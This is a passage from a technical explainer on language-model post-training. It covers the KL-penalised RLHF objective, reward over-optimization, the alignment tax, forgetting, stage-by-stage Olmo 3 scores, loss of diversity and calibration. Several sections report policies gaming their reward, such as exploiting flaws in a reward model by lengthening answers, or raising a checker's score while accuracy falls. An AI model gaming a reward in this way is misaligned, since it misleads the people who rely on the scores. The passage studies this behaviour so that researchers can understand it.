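The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the objective at the optimum is 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56, which is the logarithm of 1.75.

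Under the formula, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ and $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, for InstructGPT's $\beta = 0.02$. The reference model can still offset a factor this large, because its probabilities for whole responses also differ enormously. For two 100-token responses, they differ by a factor of $e^{50}$ if the model gives each token of one response about 1.65 times the probability it gives each token of the other.

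If the reference model gives a response a probability of zero, it stays at zero whatever its reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers only policies that also give such responses zero probability, because the KL divergence would otherwise be infinite. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, but sampling creates a similar limit. InstructGPT's policy wrote about eight responses to each prompt, so a kind of response with a probability of one in a thousand would turn up for fewer than one prompt in a hundred. RLHF can sometimes overcome this limit, because what the policy learns on one prompt can carry over to others, and a rare response can become common in steps. Still, RLHF mostly redistributes probability among responses that the earlier stages made possible.

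### Reading the optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayesian updating starts with prior probabilities, multiplies each by how well that possibility fits the evidence, and rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ corresponds to the fit with the evidence, and the trained policy approximates the posterior. With $\beta = 1$, response A remains the most likely in the example even though it has the lowest reward, because its prior probability is so high.

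The KL term guards against a faulty reward model, but on this reading it is needed even when the reward model is perfect. Without it, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response, so someone who asks for a poem twice would get the same poem. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which models trained only for reward lost fluency and variety. They note that some methods without reinforcement learning succeed by fitting a target distribution directly. From this they conclude that RLHF succeeds because it keeps the model close to a distribution, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for it.

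The equivalence holds only at the optimum, which real training never reaches. A run uses a limited number of samples and updates, and the network may not be able to represent the posterior exactly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping the run once the KL divergence reaches a set value. If so, the length of the run affects the result as much as $\beta$ does.

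Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little help in choosing settings. It also did not explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula can produce such a curve if rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Average reward at the optimum is then $\sigma^2/\beta$ higher than under the reference model, and the KL is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. However, this curve connects the optima for different values of $\beta$, and a single training run need not pass through them.

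### When a higher score stops meaning a better response

The reward in all these formulas is an estimate from a reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons. A policy trained to maximize this estimate will eventually find responses that the reward model overrates. The score then keeps rising while the quality it should measure stagnates or falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

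Measuring this with people would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their "gold" standard was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. Then they optimised a GPT-3 policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. For the optimisation they used PPO, usually with no KL penalty, and also best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

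The gold score first rose with the proxy score and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. $a$ determines the early gain and $b$ the later loss. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (a KL of about 6), then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$ (a KL of about 10). The formula held, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

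Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the decline. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

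Noise in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, and the gold score and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores two points above average on the proxy then scores, on average, one point above average on the gold standard. Since half of the apparent gain is real, more optimization would never do harm. The gold score can fall only if the relation between the two scores changes along with the policy. Gao and colleagues use length as their example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where it helps. They had seen this happen in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup.

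They also tested the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting policy, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the penalty acted like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. Ouyang and colleagues had found that labellers' ratings of InstructGPT were best with $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. The two findings are compatible, because a penalty can keep the policy from moving too far from its starting point in a run of fixed length, and so can ending the run sooner.

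These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the gold standard was a reward model, so the results don't capture any difference between what labellers chose and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### How much optimization the data can support

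Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, responses have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a policy with a KL budget of $K$ and $M$ comparisons to learn from can gain at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The budget enters because a policy that has barely moved cannot have gained much. The data enters because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and contain no information about any others, and the best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the average. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the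 number of comparisons, so that doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more.

To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses, then either selected by best-of-$n$ or reweighted the whole set with $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the formula for the optimum. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The $R^2$ was 0.803 for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for a straight line in $M$. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

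Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%, so if the rule is right, preference data has steeply diminishing returns. The exact form is less certain than the general shape, because a curve in $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, at 0.990, and slightly better with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues also only selected among existing responses, without training a policy. Their data came from a fixed set of responses, so it doesn't show how far fresh comparisons on the policy's newer outputs would raise the limit.

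### The alignment tax

A policy can also lose abilities that the reward model doesn't measure. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with PPO and a KL penalty, the model got worse at several standard language tasks. They call this kind of loss an "alignment tax" and worry that a large one would tempt developers to use unaligned models.

Their remedy was to keep pretraining during RLHF. Each update combined the PPO gradient with a gradient from ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's original training text, which adds a third term to the objective:

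$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}} [\log \pi(x)]$$

They set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight times as many pretraining examples as responses from the policy. The released InstructGPT models were trained with this term. The scores below are for models with 175 billion parameters, and "examples" means that the prompt contained worked examples of the task.

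| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pretraining text | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage), examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
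| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining text reversed the entire drop in performance on SQuAD when the prompt contained examples, and most of the drop in translation. On HellaSwag, the resulting model scored higher than GPT-3. On DROP without examples, the method recovered very little, but the SFT model's score had already fallen from 27.5 to 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause of the drop.

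A stronger KL penalty did not have the same effect. When Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times its usual value, the declines in performance on SQuAD and DROP remained and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, which contained little that resembled these tests. Next-token prediction on the original data covers a much wider range of text.

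Labellers liked the models about equally well with and without the added pretraining text, but the text made at least the smallest model less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered truthfully 31% of the time. RLHF alone raised this to 55%, while RLHF with pretraining text scored 30%. At 175 billion parameters, RLHF with pretraining text kept nearly all of the improvement, scoring 71%, against 76% for RLHF alone and 28% for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT with the added text took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

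### Why reinforcement learning may forget less than imitation

SFT may damage a model's earlier skills more than reinforcement learning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some with SFT and some with GRPO, and compared the two methods at equal performance on the new task. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept their old scores almost unchanged. The SFT models that did as well on the new task lost old skills, most severely when the new task was mathematics.

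The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from its starting point on the new task, measured by KL divergence. This divergence was measured in the opposite direction to the RLHF penalty, averaging over the original model's outputs. To test the relation more thoroughly, the researchers used a small network that they could train to completion. They first trained it on images of digits and clothing, then only on telling even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the network could be fully correct in many different ways. Forgetting on the clothing images followed a single curve in the KL divergence for both methods, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The relation was looser for the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

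The three-response example shows why the methods might differ. Suppose B and C are both correct and A is wrong. The fully correct policy closest to the reference model drops A and keeps B and C in their original proportions, at 0.83 and 0.17, which gives a KL of 1.20. Reinforcement learning tends towards such a policy because it samples from the model, and so mostly reinforces correct responses that the model already produces often. SFT moves the model towards its demonstrations. If these are all C, the model ends with C at 1.00 and a KL of 3.00, although it is no more correct than the closest policy.

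If this explanation is right, SFT should cause little forgetting when its demonstrations are close to what the model already produces. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this in two ways. In the digit experiment, they calculated the fully correct labels closest to the original network, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. They also found that methods that sample from the current model stayed closer to the original model whether or not they trained on wrong answers. This counts against another group's view that reinforcement learning has its advantage because it makes wrong answers less likely.

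Other work supports the general result but limits its scope. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting under SFT, but showed with bell-shaped distributions that SFT can forget less if the starting policy has a single peak. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves in a simplified model that SFT on new data alone drives the old behaviour to zero, while KL-regularized reinforcement learning retains it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that this difference comes partly from the targets, since SFT's target contained only new behaviour while the reinforcement learning target included the old. The proof in *A Quantitative Characterization* also shows that if a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT data is old, the model retains a share $\lambda$ of the old behaviour. InstructGPT's use of pretraining text follows the same principle.

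In InstructGPT, RLHF without pretraining text did worse than SFT on SQuAD and translation, which seems to contradict RL's Razor. But that policy was trained on a learned reward across all kinds of instructions, and nobody matched the two models for performance. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded only success or failure on one narrow task at a time. Their work therefore doesn't show that RLHF with a learned reward model causes less forgetting than SFT, and they say that any method that moves a model far enough will cause forgetting. A model can also succeed on a narrow task and still lose some ability within it. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) followed individual test problems during GRPO training and found losses that further training did not recover. Replaying earlier successful attempts better preserved the range of problems that the model could solve given many tries.

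### Why checkable tasks often do without the KL term

Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their reinforcement learning runs, and many recent pipelines also omit it when a program can check the answers. This goes against Korbak and colleagues' expectation that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, but there is less reason to use one in these cases.

The main reason is that a learned reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. A program that compares an answer with a known result scores the answer the same way however unusual the reasoning before it, so there is less need to limit how far the policy moves.

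The penalty can also hold back learning that developers want. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimal policy then solves it 2.7% of the time with $\beta = 1$, about 7% with $\beta = 0.5$, and over 99% with $\beta = 0.1$. For this problem, the penalty is therefore either an obstacle or almost irrelevant, depending on $\beta$. In open-ended writing, by contrast, keeping some probability on lower-scoring responses may be sensible because the scores can be wrong.

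Leaving out the KL term also saves memory, because GRPO with a program as the judge then needs only the policy, rather than PPO's four networks. The policy still has some protection against drifting, since it learns from its own samples and clipping discourages large steps.

But automatic checks also have gaps. A program may accept a wrong answer in the right format, or a developer may combine several checks into a score that the policy can raise without solving the task. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The original case for the KL penalty still applies when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 keeps a KL term in its RLHF stage.

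## What each stage contributes to an assistant's behaviour

The effect of a post-training stage depends on its data and on the model it starts from. Measured results are therefore less tidy than Verma's division, in which supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgement. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to its SFT counterpart, but one overall preference doesn't show which habits or abilities had changed. The results for Olmo 3 are more detailed, because its developers ran the same tests after every stage.

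### Olmo 3 after SFT, preference training and RLVR

The scores below, from Ettinger and colleagues, are for the 32-billion-parameter versions of Think, which reasons in writing before it answers, and Instruct, which does not. Think's reinforcement learning stage appears twice because the first release stopped after 750 steps and version 3.1 after 2,300. The DPO columns show the effect of preference data generated by models, not of RLHF in the strict sense.

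| Test | Think: SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 42.2 |
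| BigBench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 88.8 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 88.6 | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| AGIEval English (exams for people) | 85.9 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 71.7 | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 86.7 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 66.7 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 68.3 | 61.5 | 63.6 | 65.1 |
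| LiveCodeBench (harder programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
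| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 41.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Preference training brought the largest gains in chat, 9.5 points for Think and 27.5 for Instruct. Scores on the chat test vary by only about 1.2 points between runs, too little to explain these gains. In Instruct, preference training also improved mathematics and reasoning. It didn't improve scores on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit.

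Reinforcement learning had almost the opposite effect. It raised Instruct's AIME 2025 score from 23.3 to 57.9 and doubled Think's IFBench score, while chat scores fell. After 2,300 steps, Think was back at its SFT level on AlpacaEval 2. The choice of rewards affects this trade-off. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on exact instructions, its chat score fell as its IFEval score rose. Mixing in other tasks, including chat prompts scored by a language model, kept the chat score high.

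Knowledge changed least. Think's MMLU score stayed within about a point of its SFT level throughout, and its PopQA score ended slightly lower than after SFT. This fits the view that models learn facts mostly in pretraining.

Safety, which includes the handling of harmful requests, changed differently across the stages in the two models. Instruct scored highest straight after SFT and lost about three points afterwards. Think started far lower and gained most from the long reinforcement learning run, although none of that run's four categories of training prompts was devoted to safety. The SFT sets contained about 86,000 safety prompts for Think and 110,000 for Instruct, so the number of prompts probably doesn't explain the gap after SFT.

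AIME scores also depend heavily on how a model answers. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model as it was just after its own SFT, but used data without written-out reasoning. The AIME 2025 score fell from 66.2 to 8.2 with this training, then rose to 57.9 after two more stages, so the low score probably reflects short answers more than lost mathematical ability.

Another experiment compared preference training with imitation, using a 7-billion-parameter development version of Think. The preferred responses came from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model on most of the tests. More SFT on these responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO, which paired them with much worse ones, raised it to 72.9. The model could still learn from the contrast between good and bad responses even though imitating the good ones made it worse. In a separate comparison, based on single runs, the average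 was 71.9 when RLVR followed SFT directly and 74.1 when it followed DPO.

### Openings, headings and tone

Benchmark scores measure little of how an assistant sounds. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu et al., 2026) compares Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each training stage on 25 measures of content and form. Many of the features that distinguish the two models, such as how they open and close a response and whether they use headings, became pronounced during SFT. Preference training then made the models more alike in content. The average distance in meaning between their responses to the same prompt fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO, and RLVR reduced it only to 0.164. After RLVR, their openings, closings and use of headings differed more than they had after SFT, but their use of lists differed less.

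Preference data also affects the length of a model's responses. Language models acting as judges tend to favour longer text, as does pairing a large model's response with a small one's, and a model trained on such pairs gets wordier. For Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues therefore limited the difference in length between the two responses in each chat and multi-turn pair to 100 tokens.

Developers can also shape tone deliberately. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes post-training that aims to give a model stable traits and a consistent manner. This training uses the same algorithms as the rest of post-training, with data that developers filter or generate for the purpose, for example by removing stock phrases such as "Certainly". Little of this work was public by mid-2026. Olmo 3's data is one small public example. The SFT set for Think contains 290 prompts about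 the model's own identity, out of more than two million, and a filter removed responses that mentioned other developers.

### How much the base model can already do

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) put forward the best-known version of the hypothesis that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any preference training. Judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

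*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes URIAL, a prompt that gives a base model general instructions and three fixed examples of good answers without changing its parameters. In the paper's own tests, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat versions of the same models trained with SFT or RLHF. The researchers also took answers written by Llama 2 Chat and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position, given the same preceding text. The base model's first choice was the same token at 78% of positions, and the token was among its top three at 92%. Most of the remaining differences were in style, such as transitions and safety disclaimers.

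These percentages probably understate the effect of post-training. The base model saw the chat model's text up to each position, so it was continuing the chat model's answer rather than writing its own. One different token near the beginning can determine whether a response helps or refuses, and the two models may then agree on every token after it. In a follow-up study, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also found that URIAL did worse than instruction fine-tuning on two established chat benchmarks, especially with more capable base models.

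OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, so RLHF had little effect on the abilities these exams measure. But multiple-choice questions supply the format and the possible answers, so they leave much of an assistant's work untested.

### Whether reinforcement learning extends ability

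Most of the recent debate is about RLVR, and mainly about mathematics and code, where researchers can count correct answers. Their usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

RLVR can make a model more reliable on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, which gives it a 92% chance of solving each one at least once in 256 attempts. If RLVR raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

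Yue and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), found that RLVR often raised pass@k only when $k$ was small, and that the base model frequently did better when $k$ was large. On this reading, RLVR makes a model's existing solutions easier to sample but adds no new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests a likely cause, which is that the model gets no reward to learn from on problems it never solves, where it most needs new ways of reasoning. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), distillation from a stronger teacher does raise pass@k. If so, the limit comes from the source of the training responses, not the size of the network.

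On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses itself, should then run into the same limit as RLVR. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, tested this on the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026, using two teachers and a student with 1.5 billion parameters. They drew 256 responses per problem before and after training. For any problem that only the trained student had solved, they drew another 768 responses from the original student, and then checked the solutions by hand. After these steps, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The original student could solve 73 problems, and the two trained versions solved 65 and 63 of them. Training still made most of those problems much easier. With one of the teachers, the success rate rose on 91% of them.

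*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that a noticeable fraction of the problems the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RLVR. Some of these may have been solvable before, since a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. This is a less likely explanation for a second result, in which training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 across the whole benchmark above the base model's. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256. A fall in pass@256 may therefore come from too much practice on easy problems, and it doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new.

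*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new abilities arise when a model combines steps it can already perform. If a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the proof about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, it completes the proof in about 35% of attempts. The individual steps aren't new, but the model can now complete a proof that was practically out of reach. Whether that counts as selecting old behaviour or learning something new is partly a matter of definition.

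Evidence from inside the network is more tentative. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no detectable link with reasoning early in RLVR but a clear positive link at the end. The researchers take this as a sign that RLVR built new reasoning behaviour, though the link may have existed from the start and been too weak to detect. The review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that how severe the limit is depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. That seems the most defensible way to reconcile the conflicting results.

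These studies can't show whether RLHF teaches a model new solutions or only makes its existing ones more frequent, because RLHF relies on judges comparing responses and there is usually no correct answer to count. The closest evidence comes from Olmo 3's preference stage. With up to 32 attempts per problem, the DPO version of Think solved more AIME problems than the SFT version, so preference training did more there than make existing solutions more frequent. But the preferred responses came from another model, which could have introduced new solutions, as in distillation. RLHF usually trains on the policy's own responses, so it is more like RLVR in this respect.

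### Why responses become less varied

RLHF may make a model more reliable but its responses less varied. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after SFT and after RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. The RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike their training data, such as news articles after training on Reddit posts, and their advantage tended to grow as the inputs became less familiar. They also produced much less varied responses to the same prompt than the SFT models did, and their responses to different prompts were somewhat more alike.

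Later work shows that variety also declines at stages other than RLHF. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) finds a decline at every stage of OLMo 2 7B, from the base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three 7-billion-parameter variants of Olmo 3, including RL-Zero, which is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They generated 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

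| Variant | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the data explains why the same methods had different effects in Think and Instruct. Nearly all the responses in Think's SFT data came from two teacher models, while Instruct's data drew on more sources. Instruct regained some of the variety that the Think model it started from had lost. The two variants differ in other ways too, so comparing them isn't a controlled test of the number of teachers. RL-Zero kept its variety but solved only 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

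Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct responses only. On one coding test, less than 10% of the decline remained, so most of it had come from wrong programs disappearing. In mathematics, 57–64% of the decline remained, and on tasks with exact instructions, 83% did. In creative writing, which has no correct answers to filter by, the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A language model acting as judge still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

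Less variety also reduces the benefit of asking a model the same question several times. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on the school mathematics problems by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. On questions that invite a misconception, the same method made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

These measurements rely partly on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. But Qiu and colleagues found that similarity between embeddings had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's judgements of similarity in meaning, and no significant correlation with their judgements of similarity in form. Across 15 models released between 2024 and 2026, they also found that responses from the same model had become more alike on most measures, while responses from different models had become less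 alike in their wording and in how they open and close.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the narrowing to the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters bring this taste to their work, the reward model learns to score typical text more highly than its quality deserves. Zhang and colleagues write the learned reward as

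$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ measures the taste for text that the reference model finds probable. Substituting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponent is greater than one, so training favours responses that were already common, even over equally good ones. For example, three responses of equal quality might have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Without the bias, these probabilities would stay the same. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, training squares each probability and rescales the results, giving 0.88, 0.11 and less than 0.01. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, an $\alpha$ of just 0.1 would raise the first response's probability to 0.998.

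To check that the bias exists, the researchers examined 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the response that a base model assigned a higher probability. This supports the proposed cause, but rater bias can't explain the Olmo 3 results by itself. Think lost most of its variety during SFT, before any preference training, and no human rater judged its preference pairs. The KL-regularised objective also concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses, whether or not raters are biased.

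Some variety can still be recovered after training. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses, each with a probability. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one response at a time. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was switching off Think's written reasoning.

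### Confidence after post-training

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU. The average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

The two training objectives make such a change likely. Next-token prediction penalises a model for assigning 99% to something that happens 70% of the time, but a reward for correct answers does not. Suppose a model gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, which match their chances of being right. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1}$, or about 55. A now gets 99%, although it is still right only 70% of the time. Favouring the more likely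 answer improves accuracy, but the probability no longer reflects how uncertain the model should be.

Newer studies find the same effect and some ways around it. Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models are calibrated over the meaning of whole answers as well as over single tokens, and that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically breaks this. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues had models trained with RLHF state their confidence in words, and these statements were often better calibrated than the token probabilities. Damani and colleagues (2025) went further and made calibration part of the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model stated a confidence $q$ with each answer and received

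$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is smallest at $q = 0.7$. On a set of multi-step questions, this reduced the calibration error from 0.37 under the ordinary reward to 0.03, without reducing accuracy. Poor calibration is therefore a result of what the reward leaves out, and developers can put it back in.

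### One character among many

Post-training may also select a character. Web text contains scientists, liars, customer-service agents and fictional robots, and a base model has to predict what each would write. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many such characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit earlier writers with the general idea.

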